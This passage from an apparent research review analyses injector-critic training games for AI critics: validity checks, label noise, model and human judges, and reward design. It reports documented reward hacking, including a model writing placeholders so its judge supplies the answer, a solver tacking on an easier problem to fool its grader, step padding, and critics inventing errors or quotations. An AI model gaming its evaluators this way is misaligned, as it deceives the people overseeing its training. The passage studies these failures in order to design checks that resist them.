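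*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the same probability model to study steps that are labeled correct because at least one attempt succeeded. Those labels are least reliable when only a few attempts succeed. This suggests that many false rejects in the injector game are edits after which the solver succeeded only once or twice.

Extra attempts also take a lot of computing time. *Beyond the First Error* used about 23,000 hours on A100 chips to run eight attempts from each of nearly a million steps. Chen and colleagues' check needs attempts from both the original and the edited step, so with the same models and solution lengths, each edit would take roughly twice the computing time that *Beyond the First Error* used per step.

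### How often the labels agree with people

Developers were already using solvers to label ordinary reasoning steps, a method called *Monte Carlo estimation*, before Chen and colleagues used them to check planted errors. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a common version, in which a partial solution counts as correct if any attempt to finish it succeeds. Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to the edited step, so studies of the older method give some idea of how reliable their check is.

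*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with human labels on part of PRM800K. Across seven solvers, the labels disagreed with the human ones on 34% to 39% of steps. A larger solver did not reliably help, and the one with 32 billion parameters agreed with people less often than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Some of the disagreements may be human mistakes, since an estimated 20% or so of PRM800K's labels are wrong.

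Part of the gap arises because the solver sometimes corrects the step in question and goes on to succeed. Xie and colleagues had a model judge look for attempts that succeeded only because of such a correction, and counted them as failures. Disagreement with the human labels then fell to between 29% and 33%.

They also give an example of each kind of mistake, using a critic trained on the uncorrected labels. One solution treated 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37, and the critic gave that step 88.9 out of 100. Another correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23, and the critic gave that step only 40.3.

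Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared critics trained on labels from three sources. The scores below are from ProcessBench, where a critic must find the first error in a solution or report that there is none. Each score is out of 100 and combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions.

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Grade-school problems | Olympiad problems | Average of four sets |
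|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver success | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |

Of the critics trained on labels from the solver, the model judge and humans, the one trained on the solver's labels did best on the easiest problems and worst on olympiad problems. The comparison with the human labels is inexact because they covered a different set of solutions, but the solver and the model judge labeled the same ones. These two agreed on where the errors were in only about 40% of the solutions. Training on just those solutions gave a much better critic than training on all the solver's labels.

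Zhang and colleagues also tested stricter definitions of a correct step, requiring from two to eight successes in eight attempts. The resulting critic performed worse as they required more successes. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to accept an edit only when every attempt from it fails, since a looser rule would accept more correct steps as flaws.

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used four solvers to locate the first error in solutions from ProcessBench, with eight attempts per step, and measured how often each solver could answer each question from scratch. When a solver placed the first error too early, labeling a correct step wrong, the question was usually one it seldom answered correctly. The more capable Qwen solver placed the first error too late mostly on questions it usually got right, probably because it could repair the mistakes in the solution.

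About 90% of Chen and colleagues' training data came from problems that the solver had answered correctly in only one or two of four attempts. Ding and colleagues' results suggest that correct steps are more likely to be mislabeled on such problems. The 75% requirement removes much of this risk by excluding steps from which the solver was already likely to fail, but it doesn't help when the edit itself confuses the solver.

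Noisy labels can still train a useful critic. Ding and colleagues trained one on 101,000 solutions labeled by a small solver, using methods designed to limit the effect of wrong labels. The critic scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as one trained on human labels (56.5). But the solutions in these studies came from models trying to solve problems. None measured how often the labels are wrong when an injector is rewarded for steps that make a solver fail, and that rate could be higher.

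### What the injector learned

The share of the injector's edits that defeated the Qwen2.5-7B solver rose from 21.5% to 25.4% after one round of self-play and to 33.6% after two. The researchers collected 6,000 edits in each round to train the injector, and the final version trained on both sets. In each set, a third of the edits had failed to defeat the solver, a third had defeated it but not the critic, and a third had defeated both, which was required to count as a win.

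The injector trained without the failed edits defeated the solver only 12.1% of the time, but it had just one round of training. It should therefore be compared with the ordinary injector after one round, which defeated the solver 25.4% of the time. Training also made the injector worse at breaking the work, since 12.1% is well below its rate before training.

A likely reason is that every edit in the reduced training set had already passed the check, so whether the injector won or lost depended only on the critic's verdict. The injector could learn to avoid edits that the critic caught, but it received no penalty for edits that did no damage. Because obvious errors are easy to catch, it may have moved away from them and towards harmless changes.

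This is evidence that an injector drifts towards failed edits when nothing in its training discourages them. The failed edits earned no reward, so the drift is not evidence of gaming. Among edits that passed the check, 19.6% of this injector's edits fooled the original critic, compared with 32.5% for the ordinary injector after one round.

The rise to 33.6% is also ambiguous, because it measures how often the solver failed. The share would rise if the injector planted more genuine errors or if it wrote more correct steps that confused the solver. The penalty for failed edits would not discourage these confusing steps, since those that pass the check never incur it. Chen and colleagues do not report having people read the accepted edits to see which kind they were.

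A rough calculation suggests that whether such steps are worth writing could depend on the number of attempts the solver gets. After one round, about 3.4% of the injector's edits defeated both the solver and the new critic Chen and colleagues had trained (25.4% × 13.2%). That critic passed about 59% of the correct steps in a test set from PRM800K. Suppose it passes, at the same rate, a correct edit that lowers the solver's chance of success from 80% to 30%. The edit would win about 12% of the time with four attempts per step, which is more often than the injector's average edit, and 2.7% of the time with eight, which is less often. However, the critic might pass confusing steps less often than that, and it is unclear how easily an injector could find correct steps that do so much damage.

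The experimental setup also made it hard for the injector to discover ways to game the check. The injector first learned from about 13,000 pairs of correct and incorrect steps based on human labels, and the training penalized large departures from its starting behavior. It also had only two rounds of self-play, which gave it little chance to learn a new way to win. A longer run with weaker restraints would test the check harder.

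## Judging flaws with models and people

Some flaws leave the final answer unchanged and occur in work that no program can run, so a model or a person has to read the work and decide whether they are real. In one example from Juneja and colleagues, a solver had to decide whether

*a*/(1 + *a*²) + *b*/(1 + *b*²) + *c*/(1 + *c*²) ≤ 3/2

for all positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that add up to 3. The solver used Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages that applies here only if the graph of *x*/(1 + *x*²) curves downwards over the whole range of possible inputs. It does so only between 0 and about 1.73, and one of the three numbers could be almost 3. The proof is therefore invalid, but the inequality is true, because *x*/(1 + *x*²) is never more than 1/2. Comparing the answer with a key would reveal nothing wrong, and a solver that continued from the bad step would still answer yes.

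Flaws planted in code can also need a judge. Even when a test fails, the judge may have to decide whether the task rules out the new behavior. If no test fails, the judge has to decide whether the edit changed the behavior at all.

### Edits that split the judges

Judges can disagree because a task has more than one reasonable reading. Another of Juneja and colleagues' examples asks for the value of

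*F*(*x*) = (*x*⁵ − 1)/(*x* − 1)

at *x* = 1. The solver factors the top, cancels *x* − 1 and gets *x*⁴ + *x*³ + *x*² + *x* + 1, which equals 5 when *x* is 1. Taken literally, the question has no answer, because *F*(1) is 0/0 and the cancellation divides by zero. But if the question means the limit, the value that *F* approaches as *x* gets close to 1, then the cancellation is legitimate and 5 is right.

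Juneja and colleagues count the cancellation as an error, but they also call 5 the correct final answer, which is true only of the limit. Their critic flagged the step and a competing critic accepted it. Which critic was right depends on whether the problem is read as asking for the limit.

The step came from an ordinary solver, but an injector could create the same ambiguity by changing "as *x* approaches 1, *F* approaches 5" to "at *x* = 1, *F* equals 5". A check based on the final answer or on a solver's success would probably reject this edit, because the answer is still 5. The oracle that Juneja and colleagues use includes a validator for division by zero, which could signal an error. Mathematicians judging the edit might disagree.

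Suppose a share *v* of competent judges would call such an edit a flaw, the check consults one competent judge at random, and the critic behaves like another. The check accepts the edit with probability *v* and the critic misses it with probability 1 − *v*, so the injector wins with probability *v*(1 − *v*). That is 25% when the judges are evenly split, compared with 2% for a genuine flaw in the earlier example. A penalty of 1 for rejected edits removes this advantage, because the average reward becomes −(1 − *v*)², which is never above zero.

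Designers often use several judges because voting makes model judges more accurate on ordinary work. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, hand-labeled 788 steps from mathematical solutions. A model's verdicts matched their labels on 76% of the steps when it checked each solution once, and on 89% when they used the majority verdict from 16 checks.

Voting can make ambiguous edits more profitable, however. The table shows the injector's average reward with a penalty of 1, if the critic still behaves like a single judge:

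| Judges who call the edit a flaw | One judge decides | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 75% | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The larger panel nearly always accepts an edit that three quarters of judges consider a flaw, but the critic still takes the minority view a quarter of the time. The injector then earns 0.19 on average, about nine times as much as for a genuine flaw that the critic misses 2% of the time. This advantage shrinks if the panel always resolves the same ambiguity the same way, because the critic can learn how the panel rules. The injector would then have to find a new ambiguity.

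### How well models recognize harmless edits

Whether an edit changes a program's behavior seems less open to interpretation. Equivalent mutants, which always behave like the original program, are fake flaws under any reading of the task, but models have often failed to recognize them.

Foster and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to screen the mutants at Meta. They showed it both versions of a piece of code and asked whether the two would always do the same thing. In the sample that the researchers examined by hand, 79% of the mutants the model called equivalent really were (its precision). It recognized 47% of the 137 equivalent mutants (its recall) and missed 72. These figures count "unsure" answers as "equivalent".

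Comments in the code caused part of the problem. The researchers note that a comment announcing a bug can easily lead the judge to misclassify a harmless edit as one that changes the code's behavior. When they removed added comments and used a plain text comparison to catch identical code, precision rose to 0.95 and recall to 0.96.

The researchers attribute these high scores to easy cases rather than to the judge's skill. Most mutants either clearly changed the behavior or clearly did not, and the person labeling them had to think noticeably longer about only 10 of the 381. An injector rewarded for getting past the judge would have an incentive to produce more cases like those 10.

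At Meta, a missed equivalent mutant only wasted computing time, because engineers didn't review a new test until it had failed on a mutant. In an injector game, the same mistake would earn the injector a reward. Suppose the check used Llama's verdicts without removing the comments, with a penalty of 1 and the earlier values of *f* = 0.9 and *g* = 0.02. A fake would earn about zero on average, more than a genuine flaw, which would earn about −0.06 because the judge also rejects some real changes.

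Shu and colleagues tested 13 language models on mutants in Java and C. They report precision and recall averaged over equivalent and non-equivalent mutants, and those averages imply the approximate counts in the table.

| Judge | Equivalent mutants it would accept as flaws | Real changes it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 at Meta, before removing comments (Foster and colleagues) | 72 of 137 (53%) | 17 of 222 (8%) |
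| GPT-4, Java (Shu and colleagues) | 226 of 249 (91%) | 24 of 1,401 (2%) |
| GPT-4, C (Shu and colleagues) | 430 of 453 (95%) | 2 of 91 (2%) |
| Fine-tuned UniXCoder, Java (Shu and colleagues) | 89 of 249 (36%) | 9 of 1,401 (1%) |
| Fine-tuned CodeT5+, C (Shu and colleagues) | 15 of 453 (3%) | 11 of 91 (12%) |

GPT-4 labeled almost every pair of programs as behaving differently. Used as a validity check, it would have accepted nearly any harmless edit of these kinds as a genuine flaw. The researchers used a version from June 2023 and told it to answer only "yes" or "no", so it could not write out its reasoning first. Today's best models would probably do much better, but these studies did not test them.

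Smaller models trained for the task, such as UniXCoder with 110 million parameters, did far better than GPT-4. However, the training and test mutants were random samples from the same pool, which covered 19 Java programs and 18 C programs. An injector could make edits unlike any in that pool, and the specialized models might do worse on those.

In another study, the model usually made the opposite mistake. In *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging*, Straubinger, Kreis and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o mini 7,380 mutants from ten Python projects. For each mutant, the model tried to write a test that passed on the original program and failed on the mutant. It could declare the mutant equivalent at any point, but the researchers made it keep trying.

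The researchers compared several ways of prompting the model. With at least one of them, it declared 2,427 of the mutants equivalent. Most of these claims were wrong:

- Tests written for the mutant in question killed 1,086 of them.
- Tests written for other mutants killed another 599.
- That left 742, of which the researchers examined 122 by hand. Simple tests could kill 98 of these, and only 24 were equivalent.

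If the sample is representative, about 146 of the 2,427 mutants, or 6%, were equivalent. A validity check that relied on these claims would have rejected many genuine flaws. The total includes every mutant for which the model made the claim under any prompting method, so a single method could have a lower error rate. GPT-4o mini was also a small model by 2025 standards.

These results support running a test wherever possible, because the tests exposed mistakes the model made by reasoning alone. But even with a test, people can disagree about what counts as a program's behavior. One of the 24 mutants changed `len(unknown) == 0` to `len(unknown) <= 0`. A length is never negative, so the two conditions normally give the same result. But a Python test can temporarily replace `len` with a function that returns −1, and the two versions then behave differently.

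Straubinger and colleagues treat such mutants as equivalent in normal use, but acknowledge that a test could distinguish them by replacing Python's built-in functions. An injector that wrote its own tests could do the same to turn a harmless edit into a reproducible failure. A check that required a failing test would accept the edit unless it also banned such replacements.

### When a trained model exploits its judge

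These accuracy figures come from models that were not trained to fool the judge. Training against a judge can expose a weakness in it that seldom matters in ordinary use. In two documented cases, a model learned to get full reward from a judge without doing its task. Neither model was an injector, and both were rewarded for work the judge rated as good rather than flawed.

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas. Each prompt contained a research question from a published paper. A larger judge model received the question, the proposed idea and the paper's abstract, and gave a reward of 1 if the idea matched the paper's method.

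The trained model learned to write a placeholder, such as "... your answer here ...", where the idea should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea while reasoning, using the abstract it was given. It then compared its own idea with the abstract, found a match and gave full reward. The average reward stayed near zero for about six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the trick by reading answers that had received full reward, then changed the judge to stop it.

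An injector that had to explain its flaw to a judge could submit a harmless edit with an explanation such as "this breaks an edge case". The judge might then invent an edge case that made the claim convincing. No one has documented an injector doing this.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than 50 prompts for their judge and compared several designs on 177 ideas from training runs, labeled by seven experts. When a judge read the idea once and answered yes or no, 85% of the ideas it accepted were good. In the final design, two copies of the model debated the idea and a third decided. This judge accepted no bad ideas in any of five runs, but it rejected 70% of the good ones.

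The perfect record rests on little evidence. The reported scores imply that the judge accepted only about 17 of the 177 ideas in each run. Even if each acceptance had a 10% chance of being wrong, there would be about a 17% chance that all 17 were right. The researchers also used these same ideas to choose the design, so the result is probably better than it would be on new ones.

If the validity check in an injector game rejected 70% of genuine flaws, faking would become worthwhile once the check accepted 16% of fakes, down from 54%. These figures assume the earlier values and a penalty of 1.

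In the other case, Rahman and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve math problems. A 14-billion-parameter judge read each solution and decided, without an answer key, whether the answer was correct. The solver learned to attempt the problem it was given and then add a different, easier problem that it could solve. The judge graded the easier problem instead.

One problem asked how many minutes a woman's walk would take, including a stop at a coffee shop. The correct answer was 204, but the solver gave 2.5, a speed it had calculated along the way. It then multiplied a short row of numbers by −1/2. The multiplication was correct, and the judge gave the whole response a reward of 1.

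When the judge checked solutions step by step, the solver reached full reward within 50 to 100 training steps. When the judge gave only an overall verdict, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. In both cases, the solver's accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

A simple program solved the problem by giving no reward unless the response contained exactly one marked answer with nothing after it. With this rule, the solver trained with the best judge averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with an answer key. A judge that a model can exploit may still be useful if a program blocks the exploit, but the designers have to find the exploit first.

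Blocking one exploit also does not prevent others. When part of the reward depended on the share of steps the judge marked correct, the solver began padding its solutions with trivial steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later.

### People as judges

People can notice that a response contains a placeholder or answers the wrong question, but they also make mistakes and disagree. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT gives the most detailed account of people planting and judging flaws to train a critic. McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then write an explanation of each bug as if they had found it during code review.

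The contractors could also run a critic on the edited code. The researchers asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. This requirement made the bugs noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find.

The requirement could not show that a bug was real. A critic that catches a real bug 80% of the time will miss it at least once in three attempts about 49% of the time, while a critic that correctly ignores a fake bug will "miss" it every time. The written explanation was a better safeguard because it contained a specific claim that others could check. Graders could also use it to see exactly what a good critique should mention.

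After planting the bugs, the same contractor ranked four critiques, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own explanations. The contractor also rated whether each critique had caught each planted bug. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques more highly than independent graders did, although they sometimes admitted that a model's critique was better. A person who plants a flaw may be similarly biased when judging whether the flaw is real.

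Graders agreed more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug than when the code was unmodified, and training on the comparisons from unmodified code produced worse critics. Only the planted bugs came with descriptions, which could explain the difference in agreement, so this does not show that people agree more about bugs because they are planted. The graders were also comparing critiques, which is different from deciding whether an edit is a genuine flaw.

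For evaluation, McAleese and colleagues also collected naturally occurring bugs that people had already found in ChatGPT's answers. The planted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder for people to spot, partly because the researchers had selected only natural bugs that someone had already caught.

Without a description, the contractors missed many of the planted bugs and caught far fewer than the models did, even though they had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute this mainly to shorter reviews, followed by unfamiliarity with particular subjects or software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. If a validity check relied on reviewers who did not know what had changed, it would often reject genuine flaws.

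People can also approve flawed work that an injector or critic later treats as correct. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks that did not involve code. If such an answer were used as a clean control, a critic could lose reward for reporting a real error.

Standards can also vary between groups of experts. Engineers at Meta decided whether to add tests written by Foster and colleagues' system to the company's code. WhatsApp engineers accepted about 56% of the tests they reviewed and Messenger engineers accepted 90%, even though the WhatsApp group rated its tests at least as relevant to privacy. The groups reviewed different tests, so these figures do not measure disagreement directly, but the researchers suspect that team culture explains the gap. A validity check staffed by one team could therefore accept edits that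 another team would reject.

The time reviews take limits how much people can check. At 50 minutes each, reviewing the 6,000 edits from one round of Chen and colleagues' game would take 5,000 hours. Judging a single edit with an explanation should be much quicker than reviewing a whole program, but even at five minutes each, one round would take 500 hours.

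## What a weak check does to the critic

Each time the check accepts a planted flaw that isn't genuine, the critic loses a point for correctly finding nothing wrong. A few such losses do little harm, but after enough of them the critic learns to call sound work flawed.

### How often sound work carries the wrong label

Let *k* be the share of the critic's inputs that are clean controls, and *q* the share of accepted flaws that are fake. The critic then sees two kinds of sound work. Clean controls make up *k* of its inputs and carry the label "correct". Fakes make up (1 − *k*)*q* and carry the label "flawed". If the critic can't tell the two apart, the chance that a sound-looking piece of work carries the label "flawed" is

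(1 − *k*)*q* / (*k* + (1 − *k*)*q*)

With *q* at 0.2 and half the inputs clean, 100 inputs contain 50 clean controls and 10 fakes, so 17% of the sound work has the wrong label. If a verdict earns +1 when it matches the label and −1 when it doesn't, the critic earns 0.67 on average for passing sound work. With only 10 clean controls per 100 inputs, there are 18 fakes, and 64% of the sound work has the wrong label. The critic then loses 0.29 on average by passing sound work and gains 0.29 by flagging it.

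| Clean controls among inputs | 5% of accepted flaws are fake | 20% are fake | 50% are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 25% | 13% | 38% | 60% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 82% |

The critic scores higher by flagging sound work than by passing it once fakes outnumber clean controls, which happens when *q* is above *k*/(1 − *k*). That threshold is about 11% when 10% of the items are clean controls, and *q* can't exceed it when 50% are. The value of *q* may also rise during training, because an injector that wins more often with fakes will submit more of them.

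A real critic is often unsure whether work is sound, so it has to decide whether a suspicious sign, such as an unexplained constant, is common enough in flawed work to justify flagging it. If a quarter of the inputs are clean and every accepted flaw is genuine, flagging is the better choice when the sign is at least a third as common in flawed work as in sound work. If 20% of the accepted flaws are fake, that threshold drops to a sixth, so the critic should flag on weaker evidence. With half the inputs clean, fakes don't change the threshold, because each one adds a false "flawed" label but also takes the place of a genuine flaw.

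A few fake flaws that pass the check can cause a large share of a critic's penalties. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models as reviewers of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each of 120 designs came in a correct version and a version that failed its tests. Six of the failing versions were actually equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. The models called those six correct in 59 of 72 verdicts, and they called the genuinely buggy versions correct in 59 of 1,368. The accidental fakes therefore made up 5% of the supposed bugs but half of the supposed misses. If these verdicts had been part of a training run, half the penalties for missed bugs would have punished correct verdicts.

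### When reward rises and accuracy falls

The training record may show only improvement. In the earlier example of 100 inputs, with 10 clean controls, 18 fakes and 72 genuine flaws, a perfect critic would be right about all 100 but match only 82 labels, for an average reward of 0.64. A critic that always answered "flawed" would be right about only 72 but match 90 labels, for an average reward of 0.80, so training would favor it over the perfect critic.

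Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found that a solver's reward and accuracy can diverge in a similar way. They trained a small model on grade-school math problems and asked the model itself whether each of its answers was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a model trained with the true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled with repetitions of the final answer and empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgments of four models did not prevent the collapse.

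Giving the evaluating model the true answers to 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable, and with 1% it slipped only slightly. The logarithmic reward may help explain why so few were enough. A solution that the evaluator rates 90% likely to be right earns −0.1, and one it rates 0.1% likely earns −6.9, so a wrong answer is penalized heavily when the evaluator recognizes it. A critic that earns only +1 or −1 might need more true labels. The experiment also had no injector, so the percentages may not carry over to a critic game.

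### Learning the marks of an edit

The derivation assumes that fakes look like clean controls, but an injector's edits may be recognizable by their style. In Chen and colleagues' game, one model rewrites all the edited steps, while three models write the original solutions. Since the critic never sees rejected edits, every edited step it sees has the label "flawed". A critic that recognized the injector's style could match all those labels without checking any mathematics. It would then do well against the injector but badly on ordinary mistakes. Their critic must have learned more than this, because it also improved on ProcessBench, where ordinary models made the errors.

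Trained models do pick up such shortcuts. Eslamloo and Roy (2026), in *RXSynth*, generated 4,275 pairs of short Java snippets, one buggy and one repaired. They trained two small models to pick out the buggy version. On real bugs, the models were right 70.4% and 74.8% of the time. A rule based only on length was right 84.7% of the time, because repairs usually add code. On the 36 pairs where the repair added no code, the trained models did no better than chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored above 94% on those pairs, so the code contained enough information to find the bug.

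An injector that breaks programs by deleting safety checks could teach the critic to distrust short code, even though the critic usually sees only one version of each program and can't compare lengths.

Planted flaws can also make a critic look better than it is. For 42 of his designs, Mahmud had both a real bug and a mutant with a single changed operator. In 504 checks of each kind, the 12 models missed the real bug 28 times and the mutant only 9 times. In a related result, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training models on reasoning with inserted errors did not teach them to correct their own mistakes.

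### Inventing a reason

When sound work is labeled "flawed", a critic that must explain its verdict can earn the reward only by inventing an error. If the reward depends on the verdict alone, the invented explanation goes unpenalized. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) describes the same weakness in ordinary critic training, where critiques with faulty reasoning still earn a reward if the final judgment is right.

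Chen and colleagues' way of choosing training examples could give fakes extra weight. The critic writes four critiques of each accepted edit, and the researchers pair those that match the label with those that don't. If the critic finds no error in 90% of fakes and catches 98% of genuine flaws, its four critiques will disagree on 34% of the fakes but only 8% of the genuine flaws. If 5% of accepted edits were fakes, they would then make up about 19% of the edits that produce a pair. In every pair from a fake, training would favor the critique that invented an error over the one that correctly found none.

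Reviewers sometimes give false reasons even without this training. Mahmud had model judges examine the explanations behind 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts, and a person checked those that seemed to rest on false claims. Of these explanations, 94% named the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs and correctly explained only 41%. In one design with a faulty reset, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both answered "buggy" but blamed legal code and never mentioned the reset. A reward based on the verdict would have reinforced both explanations.

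### Untraceable flaws

An untraceable flaw looks the same as sound work to the critic, so *q* in the derivation should include untraceable flaws as well as fakes. The critic could therefore end up flagging sound work even if the validity check were perfect.

The critic learns nothing if all its attempts accept work whose planted flaw isn't genuine. But if one attempt happens to answer "flawed", an algorithm that compares attempts reinforces that attempt, including whatever reason it gave.

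The flaws a critic always misses may include many bad examples, which makes it risky to train more on them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern in SWE-Gym, where some tests reject correct repairs. Its model judges found this fault in 74% of the tasks that no attempt had solved, compared with 20% of those that some attempts had solved. The figures from human labels were 61% and 21%.

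### Self-Play Critic's changing recall

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from an injector-critic game. They measured the critic's *recall* on correct steps (the share it passes) and on wrong steps (the share it flags). They used two test sets, one from PRM800K and one from DeltaBench, a collection of much longer solutions by reasoning models.

| | Correct steps, PRM800K | Wrong steps, PRM800K | Correct steps, DeltaBench | Wrong steps, DeltaBench |
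|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before critic training | 24.1% | 81.6% | 21.8% | 74.7% |
| Critic before self-play | 67.8% | 74.2% | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| Critic after round 1 | 59.4% | 86.1% | 68.4% | 49.3% |
| Critic after round 2 | 74.8% | 76.9% | 68.2% | 52.8% |

After the first round of self-play, the critic caught more wrong steps on PRM800K but also flagged about 110 more of the 1,341 correct ones, as false accepts would predict. Its average score still rose from 71.0% to 72.8%, so the average alone would have hidden the increase in false alarms. On DeltaBench, however, the same critic became much less likely to flag both correct and wrong steps. False labels that made the critic flag more steps in general would not explain both results. The critic may have responded differently to short and long solutions, since it was trained only on short ones.

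The improvement in round 2 does not show that more self-play repaired the damage, because the researchers retrained the pre-self-play critic on data from both rounds and changed which versions of the models played each other. They do not state what share of the critic's training steps were clean or measure how many accepted flaws were fake, so the cause of the changes in recall is unclear.

The table also shows that the original model already flagged most correct steps. Training on critiques that agreed with human labels corrected much of this before self-play began. Many other models have the same bias. Mahmud's 12 reviewers rejected between 2% and 59% of correct designs, and together they made 325 such mistakes but missed only 59 genuine bugs. False accepts would therefore worsen a bias toward flagging correct work that many critics already have.

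Researchers could measure this effect by training identical critics on data with known shares of fake flaws and comparing how often they flag sound work. No study of an injector-critic game appears to have done so. Juneja and colleagues report precision and recall for their finished critic, but those figures don't isolate the effect of false labels. Their critic also trains on edits from earlier versions of the injector so that it doesn't forget old errors. If the check accepted fakes among those edits, the false labels could return in later rounds.

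### Critics trained on true labels

Experiments without an injector show how much the source of a critic's reward matters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve hard math problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker judge model read each solution and critique. The critic's reward was the share of the judge's verdicts that went against the solution, so the critic gained nothing by admitting that a solution was right.

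Early in training the critic often conceded, but later rarely did, despite instructions to confirm correct solutions. It found real gaps in the reasoning but also raised trivial ambiguities, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions. The debates still made the judge harder to fool than it was without a critic.

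In a separate experiment, the researchers stopped training the solver and rewarded the critic for matching the true label. The critic learned to judge new solutions reasonably well, so an inability to recognize sound work does not explain its earlier refusal to concede. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or rarely changed its verdict. True labels can therefore be much less useful for training when the reward depends on an unreliable judge.

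A badly balanced reward can have similar effects without any false labels. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a critic according to whether a solver gave the right answer after reading its critique. One formula gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. The critic became too aggressive, and the solver changed more right answers into wrong ones. Two other formulas made the critic too reluctant to suggest changes. With each formula, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind. Rewarding it for matching the true labels improved its judgment of both. A similar imbalance could also have contributed to the changes in Self-Play Critic's recall.

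### Random and patterned label noise

Most research on wrong labels in reinforcement learning concerns solvers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that performance usually stayed close to normal with up to 30% of labels corrupted. On math and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% corrupted. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), however, found measurable losses with 20–30% corrupted.

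A critic probably tolerates less label noise than a solver. If an answer key is wrong, few of the solver's answers may match it, so almost none are rewarded. A critic has only two verdicts, so a wrong label always rewards the wrong one. If a share *η* of the labels flip at random, the average advantage of a right verdict is multiplied by 1 − 2*η*. With 20% of labels flipped, 60% of the advantage remains, and with 50% flipped, none does. At 70%, the advantage is negative, so the critic would learn to give wrong verdicts.

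Random flips also make individual updates noisier. Let *p* be the probability that the best possible critic would give to a step being correct. According to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, the average squared size of the update from that step is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 4*η*) + *η*

For a step that is almost certainly correct (*p* = 0.99), this is about 0.01 without flips and 0.11 with 10% flips, so easy steps that should barely change the critic become a major source of noise.

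Fakes are worse than random flips because they put false labels only on sound work. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models the two directions of error separately and cites evidence that an imbalance between them can make training collapse. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) studied patterned errors in code training by adding problems whose tests failed correct programs or passed incorrect ones. Both kinds made training settle early on a poorer result or collapse completely. The models in these studies were also solvers, so the results show that patterned errors are risky but not what level of them a critic could tolerate.

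### What false rejects remove

False rejects can make a critic too lenient. In a game that drops rejected edits, the critic never receives the genuine flaws that the check wrongly rejects, and these are likely to be the subtle ones. Chen and colleagues' check, for example, rejects every error that the solver recovers from. If an injector plants equal numbers of obvious and subtle flaws, and the check accepts 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, three quarters of the flaws the critic receives will be obvious.

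*DeepCritic* (2025) applies an even stricter filter to ordinary wrong solutions. It looks for a step from which every attempt to finish the problem fails. Every attempt from later steps must also fail, and more than half of the attempts from each earlier step must succeed. It discards solutions with no such step. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but excludes solutions that go wrong gradually.

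In Juneja and colleagues' game, rejected flaws keep the label "correct". In the example above, 70% of the subtle flaws would have that label, so a critic would do best to pass subtle flaws.

Xie and colleagues show that training on labels that mark wrong steps as correct can make a critic lenient. Averaged over the four parts of ProcessBench, a critic trained on their uncorrected solver labels located the error in 20% of flawed solutions and passed 71% of sound ones. When they corrected the labels for cases where the solver had recovered from a wrong step, a critic trained on the new labels located the error in 35% of flawed solutions and still passed 72% of sound ones.

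## Designing checks and rewards that resist gaming

Designers can discourage faking by changing the rewards, the check or both. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train an injector to hide security weaknesses in edits to real web applications and a critic to review those edits. The table compares the injector's and critic's rewards with those of four games from earlier sections. Two of these are code-repair games, in which a solver tries to fix the bug and *s* is the share of its attempts that succeed.

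| Game | Check rejects the edit | Flaw caught or repaired | Flaw missed or not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Juneja and colleagues | −1 | 0 | +1 |
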